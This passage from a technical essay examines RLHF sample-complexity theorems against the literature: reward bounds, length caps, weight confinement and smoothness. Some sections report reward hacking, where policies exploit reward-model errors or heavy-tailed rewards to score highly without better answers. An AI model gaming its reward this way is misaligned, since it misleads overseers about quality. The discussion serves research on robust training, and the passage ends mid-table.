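The same slope appears in formal guarantees. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in d fixed features of the prompt and response. If the feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, every reward lies between −LB and LB. Apart from a regularisation term, their bound on the error in the weights is proportional to

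√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ), with γ = 1/(2 + e^−LB + e^LB),

where n counts comparisons. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same error by about 875. In the table, going from a gap of 1 to a gap of 5 multiplies it by only 30. The theorem is more pessimistic because it uses the smallest possible slope throughout and gives no credit for the fact that near-unanimous labels also vary less.

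Rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't help. Dividing every score by 10 shrinks the range, but the preference model must then multiply each gap by 10 to predict the same choices. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes that human preferences come from a Bradley–Terry reward between 0 and 1. Because the scale matters, this is a strong claim about people. It implies that no response beats another more than 73% of the time, which is implausible for a question with one correct answer.

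*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids the factor exponential in the reward range R. The learner chooses which responses annotators compare. If annotators always compared new responses with those of a weak starting model, the new ones would win nearly every time, and the labels would carry little information about how to improve further. The method therefore periodically replaces the comparison model with the best policy found so far. Once the reward gap between the compared responses is at most 1, converting an error in preferences into an error in rewards multiplies it only by a factor proportional to R, not e^R.

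The number of samples their theorem requires grows like R⁷. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, so the improvement matters mainly for very lopsided preferences. The proof also requires fresh labels during training and assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a simplified version of the algorithm reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 36.1% for a standard method that repeatedly collects new preferences.

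*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the complexity of the reward class from the error bound by estimating the parameters of a general reward model directly, without a covering number. The new bound guarantees that the error goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, which the earlier bound for nonlinear rewards did not. But it still divides by the smallest logistic slope. With a linear reward, 100 parameters, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, it limits the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps to about 0.61 if no gap exceeds 1. If gaps can reach 5, the limit is 18, which is vacuous.

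The error also grows with √d, where d is the number of trainable parameters, and the theorem requires the comparisons to provide information about every direction in parameter space. Each comparison supplies one direction, so meeting this condition takes at least d comparisons. A developer who trains all 7 billion parameters of a reward model on 100,000 comparisons can't meet it.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that the number of comparisons grows like ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε² when the learner only has to identify the best response to each prompt. The result assumes that the best response leads all others by a fixed margin and that the candidate reward functions form a compact set. But the lemmas behind it show that certain constants are positive and give no values for them. For learning with fresh feedback, the proof also uses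 the fact that KL-regularised training changes a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(2B/β) when rewards lie between −B and B. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 485 million.

### Rare but enormous rewards

If the reward is unbounded, a policy may also earn a high reward without producing better responses, even with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a trained reward U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t eventually falls more slowly than e^−ct for every positive c. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average U with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but their average V is no higher than that model's.

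For example, suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy that behaves like the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise picks a response scoring above 1,000 raises the average score by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that instead picks a response scoring above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times raises it by at least as much, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^−t, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 10. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 prevents such large gains at a small KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, a divergence of 0.00015 can then change the average reward by at most 0.009.

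Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models, but a sample of 30,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, and future reward models may behave differently.

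### Experiments with bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether bounding the reward improves training. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the data, where 50% means no change.

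| Treatment of the reward-model score | Range | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fixed limits | 0.1% |
| Standardise by running mean and standard deviation | No fixed limits | 0.03% |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | Limits move during training | 0.0% |
| Log of the sigmoid, after subtracting a reference score | At most 0, no lower limit | 47.6% |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1, but the scale moves | 67.0% |
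| Sigmoid, after subtracting a reference score | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping around a moving mean failed completely, probably because the limits rose along with the policy's scores. The two best of these treatments keep the reward between 0 and 1. But bounding the reward isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. This happened late in training with a sigmoid shifted to the right, which rises slowly at first and then abruptly.

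Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounding rewards to its effect on the critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Their results support bounded rewards mainly as a way to stabilise PPO, and don't test the theorem's claim about fresh prompts. When the reward was left untreated, the reward-model score kept rising on test prompts while the win rate fell, because of a problem with the learned reward rather than the number of prompts.

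Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* why the shape of the reward within its limits also matters. In their example, a reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to 23%, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. Both sets of rewards are bounded and rank the answers in the same order. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that, when rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best reward function gives B to every response whose value to the user is above a threshold for that prompt and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value to the user of the resulting policy's responses.

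### Checking a particular run

A developer can check a run by tracing the reward from the scorer to the number the software averages and writing down its range at each stage. The possibilities for the example run with β = 0.01 are as follows.

| Quantity | Width of its range |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 |
| Pass or fail, standardised within groups of 16 | At most 7.75, but the average is always 0 |
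| Pass or fail minus the unclipped KL term | No fixed limit |
| The same, with each response's total log-ratio clipped at 10 | 1.2 |
| The same, with each token's log-ratio clipped at 10 | 1,639 |

The last two rows differ only in where the clip acts. Clipping each token's log-ratio at 10 still allows a total of 81,920 over a full-length response, which raises the error bound from 0.022 to about 30. A clip of 10 in a configuration file may refer to either version, so the developer has to check the code. The reward is also unbounded if the software clips the score before subtracting an unclipped KL term.

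The clip must also apply to each response's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that squashes the average reward instead. Near the ceiling, raising the average further adds almost nothing to this objective, so the best policies reach a high average with as little KL divergence as possible. When errors are heavy-tailed, rare and enormous rewards raise the average with the least KL divergence.

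The log should record how often each limit takes effect, with separate counts for the upper and lower limits and for early checkpoints and the final policy. If 40% of the final policy's responses reach the upper limit, they all get the same clipped reward, and the guarantee covers only the clipped reward. For the KL term, the developer can compare the share of clipped rollouts with 3.7%, the share that balances sampling error and bias in the example run.

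The clip is still needed even if no rollouts are clipped in testing. If none are clipped on 10,000 fresh prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of prompts would produce a clipped rollout under the same sampling procedure. But without the clip, the reward on those prompts could be arbitrarily large, so the largest logged reward can't be used as an upper bound.

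## Checking the length limit

The length limit seems to be the easiest of Su and Wu's assumptions to meet, because every training run stops a response after some number of tokens. The example run stops at 8,192. Theorists want such a limit because an objective that depends on the infinite future can be impossible to learn from any finite number of samples.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this for goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot eventually reaches the goal". In their example, a learner starts in state g and has two actions. At each step, one action moves it to the target h with probability p, and the other moves it to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise it stays in g. The learner knows neither p nor which action is which. Its goal is to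 eventually reach h, which is certain if it always takes the first action and impossible if it always takes the second. If p is one in a million, a learner that takes 10,000 steps has a 1% chance of ever leaving g. If it never leaves, it has to guess which action is right. No fixed number of steps is enough, because p could be smaller still.

A deadline solves this problem. Suppose the goal is to reach h within 1,000 steps, with an acceptable error of 0.05. If even the right action reaches h in time less than 5% of the time, every policy is within 0.05 of the best one. Otherwise, p is at least about 0.00005, and 60,000 steps give a 95% chance of seeing the learner leave g. So 60,000 steps are enough for every p. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that a temporal-logic goal is learnable in this sense exactly when whether the learner has met it is always settled within some fixed number of steps.

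*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, by Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), proves that any objective is learnable if a procedure can compute its value by successive approximation, though some objectives that don't meet this condition are learnable too. Discounted reward meets the condition because later steps count for less. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and counts for 1% less than the step before, the first 917 steps determine the total to within 0.01, and the proof replaces the objective with one that ends after that many steps. "Eventually reach h" has no such cut-off, because a learner that has spent a million steps in g may still reach h or never reach it.

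### What a longer limit costs in the bound

Because the length limit T is inside the logarithm in Su and Wu's bound, raising it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens adds only d·ln(1,000) to the complexity term, or about 6.9 per trainable parameter. Doubling the example run's limit to 16,384 would add 0.69 per parameter. Both figures assume that the smoothness constant L_step is no larger for long texts than for short ones.

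The proof would also work with a limit on each policy's average response length. Two policies can diverge only at a token they write, so the chance that their responses differ depends on the average number of tokens, not the maximum. If every policy in the class averaged at most 2,000 tokens, 2,000 could replace T even if a few responses ran to a million tokens. But nobody can check the average for every policy in the class, and a hard limit makes that check unnecessary.

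### Learning from whole solutions or from answers alone

Other theorists find that length can matter far more. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that choose each token deterministically, and assumes that one model in the class produces every training example. The learner sees either the whole chain of T tokens or only the last token, which is the answer. The main results are for a two-token vocabulary and a class of next-token rules with VC dimension D.

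If the learner sees whole chains, the number of examples it needs grows at most like D·log T, because n chains contain nT places where the rule chooses a token, and rules from a class of dimension D can make those choices in at most about (nT)^D ways. If the learner sees only the answers, the number can grow like D·T. For example, when D = 10 and T = 8,192, there is a class for which any learner given fewer than 40,960 such examples has at least an 80% chance, on some target, of ending up with an error rate of 25% or more.

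Later work removes the dependence on length when the learner sees whole chains. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) does so but introduces an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than D. It also shows that when the learner sees only answers, growth with length can occur at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids the extra factor by using the Littlestone dimension, a measure from online learning, but this can be infinite even for very simple rules.

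Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, achieves the best possible rate, at which learning to reproduce an entire chain takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token. The result holds for any stopping rule, with or without a cap, as long as every response eventually ends. But Li's method is computationally intractable, and Li proves that picking any model that fits all the training chains can require a factor of log T more examples. For small vocabularies, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, give a practical alternative that trains several models on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by a vote among them. With a failure probability of 0.05, their theorem requires 19 models at 8,192 tokens and 26 at a million.

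The example run is closer to learning from answers alone, because its reward depends only on the final answer. Su and Wu's logarithm is still consistent with the linear growth with length that Joshi and colleagues found. Joshi and colleagues also show that a finite class F needs only about ln|F| examples, whatever the length, and bounded, smooth parameters make a class behave like a finite one. The hard cases contain at least 2^(DT) clearly different policies. Any cover of such a class needs at least that many members, so Su and Wu's term d·ln(12·L_seq·B/ε) must be at least DT·ln 2. The linear dependence on length is then implicit in L_step or B.

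*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for outcome feedback. It proves that learning from the total reward of recorded trajectories is no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Under its bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories for the same error. The data must also cover every state and action that the target policy reaches. In many environments this is much easier than covering every trajectory, because different paths lead to the same state. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so the last state and action identify the entire trajectory, and covering states and actions is no easier than covering trajectories.

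### How a cap changes the objective

With a length limit, training maximises the chance of a correct answer within T tokens. *SIRI* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the first T tokens contain a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the example run, a sound argument that would reach its answer at token 9,000 therefore earns the same reward as a wrong answer.

A length limit can change which policy is best. Suppose a short method solves 70% of problems in 2,000 tokens, while a careful one solves 90% but takes 12,000. Under a limit of 8,192 tokens, the careful method scores 0, so the short one is the better policy under the guarantee. If users then get a limit of 32,768 tokens, the trained policy scores 20 percentage points lower than the careful method, which the same model could have expressed.

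*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tests three ways of treating overlong responses. The first gives truncated responses a punitive reward. The second leaves them out of the update, which raised the score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 30 to 36. The third is a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns +1, but one that takes 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. A wrong answer normally earns −1 but can now earn as little as −2, so the reward range widens from 2 to 3 and the error bound grows by half.

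Leaving out truncated responses doesn't always help. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that, in a final training stage with a 32K limit, penalising them instead improved all four scores by 1.2 to 2.9 points. Leaving them out can also make a worse policy look better. Suppose one policy finishes half its responses and gets 90% of those right, while another finishes all of them and gets 80% right. The first solves only 45% of problems but scores higher if the average covers only finished responses.

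In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) instead force the model to answer when it reaches its reasoning limit, usually 12,288 tokens. The software inserts a phrase that ends the reasoning, and the model then has up to 2,048 tokens for its solution.

| Treatment of overlong responses | Reward | What the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|
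| Count as failures | 0 | Success within the limit |
| Penalise gradually near the limit | Correctness minus a penalty | A mixture of success and brevity |
| Leave out of the update | None | Success within the limit, although the optimiser is aiming at something else |
| Force an answer | Depends on the forced answer | Success with the same interruption in use |

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) cuts the reward only for unusually long responses, and only on prompts where every rollout is correct. Whether a 6,000-token response loses its reward then depends on the length of the other rollouts, so this cut, like group normalisation, counts as part of the optimiser.

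Truncation affects the optimiser in other ways. *DLER* (2025) reports that it makes rewards more variable, which biases GRPO's estimates of how much better one rollout is than another and lowers accuracy. Normalising rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group restored the accuracy. These problems make it harder to find a good policy, and a finite T does not prevent them.

Length limits differ widely between runs. Khatri and colleagues mostly use 16,384 tokens, including 2,048 for the prompt, and also test a reasoning budget of 32,768. *PAEC* (2026) describes 8,192 tokens as a common budget and uses a shorter one. About a tenth of its responses hit the limit early in training, but the share soon fell and stayed low. The share rose in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), where a reward that increased with length made 52.9% of responses too long by step 54, and performance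 collapsed.

### Environments that answer back

An agent that repairs software writes a command, reads the result and writes another. The result may come from a test server or search engine, which adds text that the model didn't choose, and the same command may produce different results on different days. Su and Wu instead assume that the next state is only the current text plus the token that the model chose.

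The smoothness argument still holds after this change. If two policies have written the same text, the environment's reply has the same probabilities under both, so one can link the replies as well as the tokens. The policies can then diverge only where the model writes, and T becomes the number of tokens it writes over the whole episode. With 50 turns of up to 2,000 tokens, T is 100,000, which adds 2.5 per parameter to the example run's complexity term. The expected reward f_θ(x) now averages over the environment's replies as well as the model's tokens, but it still lies between 0 and 1.

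Uniform convergence also holds if each episode starts from a clean copy of the environment with an independently drawn task. Su and Wu warn that interactive trajectories can depend on one another over time, and that their proof would then need different tools. Turns within an episode can depend on one another without causing a problem here, because the whole episode contributes a single reward, but dependence between episodes can reduce the number of independent samples. Suppose an agent works through 10,000 tasks in 100 containers, and each container keeps its files for 100 tasks. A file the agent breaks in the first task may spoil the other 99. In the worst case there are only 100 independent samples, and for a single policy the 95% error margin rises from 1.4 points to 13.6.

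Estimating f_θ(x) also becomes harder with tools. For plain text, a developer can compute how likely any policy is to write a given response by running only the model. With tools, the developer also has to run the environment. Reusing fixed random numbers, as Ng and Jordan do, requires control over the environment's randomness, which a developer doesn't have on a live website. Li's theorem allows tool observations, but only as part of a context that stays fixed while the model acts.

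Agents may also have goals with no natural end, such as never deleting a customer's files. Yang, Littman and Carbin show that "never" goals are as unlearnable as "eventually" goals. A cap on episode length makes the goal learnable by changing it to "not within this episode". If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a file at each step, it does so in 0.1% of 1,000-step episodes. Over a million steps of continuous use, the chance that it deletes at least one file is 63%.

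### What to measure

The log should record whether each rollout ended because the model finished, it reached the token or turn limit, or the software forced an answer. A longer limit could change the trained policy's score by at most the share of rollouts that were truncated. Suppose the policy solves 62% of fresh problems within 8,192 tokens, and 10% of its responses hit the limit and count as failures. With any longer limit, the same policy would solve between 62% and 72%, apart from sampling error. For the model trained with a penalty on overlong responses, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports gains of 0.7 to 1.6 points from raising the test-time limit from 32K to 64K tokens.

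If the deployed limit is shorter than the trained one, the developer can rescore the existing rollouts and count only the correct answers that finish within the deployed limit. Both limits must cover the same tokens. A 16,384-token limit that includes the prompt leaves 14,336 tokens for the response after a 2,048-token prompt, but only 6,384 after a 10,000-token one. An agent's tool results may also count toward the limit. The developer should also confirm that the deployed system forces an answer the same way the training software does, and that training reset the environment between episodes.

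A low truncation share at the end of training doesn't show that the limit was harmless. The policy may have abandoned longer methods because they never earned a reward, as in the example of the short and careful methods. A high share at early checkpoints gives some warning of this, but we would need another training run with a higher limit to find out how well the longer methods would have done.

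## Checking that the parameters are confined and the policy is smooth

Su and Wu's other two assumptions are that the model's parameters stay within a distance B of the origin and that L_step limits how fast the next-token probabilities change with the parameters.

Any finished model has finite weights, so it lies within some finite distance of the origin. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured an average absolute weight of 0.0124 in Qwen2.5-7B. A model with 7 billion weights of that average size has a Euclidean norm of at least about 1,040. But the assumption requires a single bound B that holds for every model the run could have produced from any draw of prompts.

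A developer can partly avoid fixing B in advance by applying the theorem to radii of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with an allowed failure probability of δ/2 for the first radius, δ/4 for the second, and half as much each time after that. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so the developer can use the smallest radius on the list that contains the finished model. For a radius of 2,048, the eleventh on the list, the extra term is 11·ln 2, or about 7.6, which is negligible next to a complexity term proportional to 7 billion. The developer still needs a smoothness constant for each radius, and "near-optimal" then means close to the best policy inside the chosen radius.

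### Weight decay

At each update, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. This pulls weights towards zero but does not bound them by itself, because a large enough gradient can still move a weight further out. The weights are bounded only if the optimiser's step, before decay, has a maximum size. If that step changes each weight by at most η, decay offsets the largest possible step when ηλ|w| = η, which is at |w| = 1/λ. A weight that starts below 1/λ in magnitude can therefore never exceed it.

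Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, comes close to this. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so its push is usually about η whatever the gradient's size. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) study AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. They assume that every step uses the whole dataset and that the learning rates never rise and have an infinite sum. They prove that if AdamW converges under these conditions, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss among models with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value.

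In practice, weights can exceed the limit. Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer with decay coefficients of 1 and 2, for which the limits are 1 and 0.5. The largest weight stayed within these limits with some settings of Adam's averages, but exceeded them with the default settings. Without decay, it kept growing.

The result means little for reinforcement learning because the learning rates are so small. Over 1,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, they add up to 0.001. With λ = 0.1, decay then shrinks each weight by 0.01% over the whole run. The limit of 1/λ is 10, about a thousand times a typical weight, and 7 billion weights of size 10 would have a norm of about 840,000. Miahi and Belilovsky set weight decay to zero in their main reinforcement learning experiments, so those runs don't have even this limit.

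Weight decay does strictly limit the size of the weights with Muon, a newer optimiser whose updates have a fixed maximum size. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that weight decay of strength λ then keeps each matrix's spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, at or below 1/λ. They give no such guarantee for AdamW.

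### Gradient clipping and adapters

Gradient clipping often caps the gradient's norm at 1. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, each step then moves the parameters by at most 10⁻⁶, but enough steps in the same direction can still move them any distance. Clipping limits the step even less with Adam, because scaling all gradients by the same factor scales the numerator and denominator of Adam's update equally and leaves the step almost unchanged.

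Clipping also can't make the policy smooth, although Su and Wu cite it for that purpose. Smoothness depends on how the network's output probabilities change with its parameters, and clipping only changes the updates to those parameters. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and gives token A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1000θ)). Moving θ from −0.005 to 0.005 raises this probability from 0.7% to 99.3%, whether or not the optimiser clips its gradients.

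Low-rank adapters reduce the number of trainable parameters d but don't limit how large those parameters can grow. An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, so in the smallest case it adds a·b to a single weight. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1,000, b = 0.001 produce the same policy, and therefore the same KL penalty, but their norms are 1.4 and 1,000. Raising b by 0.001 changes the product by 0.001 in the first case and by 1 in the second, so the smoothness constant grows with the radius. An adapter run therefore needs a limit on its parameters for both assumptions to hold.

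Adapters also usually train at higher learning rates. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ in *The Path Not Taken*. These rates make each step 10 to 100 times as large as it would be at 10⁻⁶.

### A limited number of small steps

A run with a fixed number of steps confines its parameters if each step has a maximum size. Miahi and Belilovsky derive that maximum for Adam. With the default settings, the latest gradient makes up 10% of the average in the numerator, and its square makes up 0.1% of the average in the denominator. Older gradients fade more slowly from the denominator, so every gradient's share there is at least a hundredth of its share in the numerator. Since an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the denominator's average is at least a hundredth of the numerator squared. The denominator is the square root of that average,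 so it is at least a tenth of the numerator's magnitude, and a step can't exceed 10η, where η is the learning rate.

Many language-model developers give the latest squared gradient a weight of 5% instead. The same argument then limits each step to √2·η, or about 1.41η. Steps near the larger limit require very unusual gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky got a step of 6.57η after 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by 12 large ones. Steady gradients produce steps of η.

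The table shows how far 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can move a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Size of each step | Movement of each weight | Distance moved by the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| η (typical, not guaranteed) | At most 0.001 | At most 84 |
| 1.41η (limit for a 5% share) | At most 0.0014 | At most 118 |
| 10η (limit for the default) | At most 0.01 | At most 837 |

Weight decay, if used, moves a typical weight by about another 10⁻⁹ per step. Plain gradient descent has no maximum step size unless the developer clips the gradients. Clipping at a norm of 1 would limit the whole model's movement to at most 0.001 per step, so clipping is useful here when combined with a step limit.

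Su and Wu's proof works just as well for a ball centred on the reference model. For the example run, a radius of 118 around that model can replace a radius of at least 1,040 around the origin. This lowers the complexity term by only about 2.2 per parameter, because the term depends on the logarithm of the radius. For the same reason, allowing 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 adds only 2.3 per parameter, so a developer who plans to stop when progress stalls can set a high maximum in advance.

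The centre of the ball must not depend on the training prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who use reinforcement learning on previously collected responses often fine-tune the model on the same data first. In that case, the ball should be centred on the model as it was before both stages, and its radius should include the steps of both.

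*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives the confinement from the training method in a simplified setting, without fixing the number of steps. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and response, with a weight vector of length at most D. Gradient-based training on the KL-regularised objective then keeps the parameters within 3D of the origin. But a transformer's internal features change during training, and nobody knows D for a real task.

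### Counting the stored models

Sutherland's count of storable models requires no assumption about the size of the parameters or the smoothness of the network. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, d parameters can represent at most 2^(16d) different policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1·d.

Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and counting its possible values would double the figure to 22.2·d. But in the standard arrangement, which Miahi and Belilovsky describe, the model runs on a copy rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format, so the policy that writes the responses is always one of the 2^(16d) possible policies.

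This count usually gives a better guarantee than Su and Wu's assumptions do. For a gap of ε, it requires about 5.5·d/ε² prompts, while their formula requires about 2·d·ln(12·L_seq·B/ε)/ε². The two are equal when 12·L_seq·B/ε is 16. Their formula requires fewer prompts only below that point, where the policies in the ball differ little in expected reward. Any two are within 2.7ε of each other on every prompt, which is 13 percentage points when ε = 0.05. For the example run, with a radius of 118 and a very optimistic L_step of 1, their formula requires about seven times as many prompts as the count.

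A developer can reduce the count by including only the values a weight can reach within the step limit. BF16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so its values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A weight that starts at 0.01 and moves by at most 0.0014 can end on about 46 of them. For such weights, the natural logarithm of 46, which is 3.8, replaces the 11.1 for all BF16 values. Weights near zero can reach more values, because BF16 values are much closer together there.

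Finite complexity is therefore easy to achieve, and the size of the complexity term depends mainly on the number of trainable parameters. The example run has 7 billion of them, whether each contributes 3.8, 11.1 or 20 to the term. The rank-8 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 1/256 as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself.

### Sensitivity to inputs and to parameters

Su and Wu say that neural networks are Lipschitz under standard conditions. A well-known theorem about self-attention, which transformers use to process text, appears to contradict them. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the text. The weights depend on dot products, which measure how well two vectors match. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the output of self-attention can change arbitrarily fast as the input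 vectors change.

They illustrate this with one-dimensional vectors. If a token's own value is 0, every dot product with it is 0, so the token gives all tokens equal weight. A slight increase in its value shifts weight towards the larger values, and the output changes faster when the values are more spread out. With three tokens valued at 0, 10 and −10, raising the first by 0.001 changes its output by about 0.07. If the other two are 100 and −100, the same increase changes the output by about 6.7. The spread has no limit, so no constant bounds the rate of change.

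This theorem is about sensitivity to inputs, while Su and Wu need a limit on sensitivity to parameters. For example, a network that ignores its input and outputs 1,000·θ has no sensitivity to inputs but a sensitivity of 1,000 to its parameter θ. The theorem also requires unbounded inputs, but a language model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for self-attention restrict the inputs to a bounded region, and that this restriction matters little in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite.

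A similar argument shows that L_step exists for an ordinary transformer. Kim and colleagues point out that any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on a compact set. If the next-token probabilities are a smooth function of the parameters, they have a finite Lipschitz constant on any ball for each text. A finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many texts, so the largest of these constants is finite. For smooth networks, Su and Wu's smoothness assumption therefore follows from the limits they place on parameters and length.

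Some common components aren't smooth. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its subnetworks, and a tiny change in the parameters can send the token to a different one. Sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens has the same problem, because a tiny change can replace the fiftieth token. Rounding to BF16 also creates jumps, because as a master weight gradually changes, its rounded value stays the same and then moves all at once. Strictly speaking, no policy that runs on rounded weights is Lipschitz in the master weights. The count of stored models still applies in all these cases.

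### How large the smoothness constant can be

L_step may exist and still be very large. Newhouse and colleagues describe how a network's sensitivity to its weights depends on its layers' sensitivity to their inputs. A change to an early layer's weights alters that layer's output, which the later layers then process and can amplify. If a network has 30 layers and each can double a difference in its input, a change in the first layer's output can grow by a factor of 2²⁹, or about 540 million.

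To keep this sensitivity small during training, they limited the norms of the weight matrices at every step. They then multiplied or added the layers' Lipschitz constants to get an upper bound for the whole network. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, while an ordinary one reached 39.4%. To match that accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

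If L_step were 10²⁶⁴, it would add 608 per parameter to Su and Wu's complexity term. But the bound describes a worst case, and the trained model was far from it. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The true constant may be far smaller than the bound, but finding a neural network's exact constant is computationally hard.

Known bounds on the Lipschitz constant of self-attention also grow with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) finds that one attention layer's constant grows with the square root of the text length in the worst case and roughly with the fourth root on real text.

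Doubling the example run's length limit therefore adds more than the 0.69 per parameter that it would add if L_step were fixed. If each of 30 layers became √2 times as sensitive, a bound that multiplies the layers' sensitivities would rise by a factor of about 33,000. That would add 10.4 per parameter, nearly as much as the full per-parameter count for 16-bit models. If each layer's sensitivity grew only as the fourth root of the length limit, it would add 5.2.

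A developer can't establish L_step by experiment either, because the theorem needs an upper limit and comparing models can only give a lower one. Suppose two checkpoints are 0.1 apart in parameter space and their next-token probabilities after some text differ by 0.5 in total. L_step is then at least 5, but another pair of models or another text could give a much larger value.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

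Reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights exactly as they were. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for over 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

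They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable, because the spacing of BF16 values depends on the size of the weight. For a weight of 0.0001, the tolerance would hide a 10% change. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. The table gives some of their results.

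| Starting model | Training | Stored weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% |
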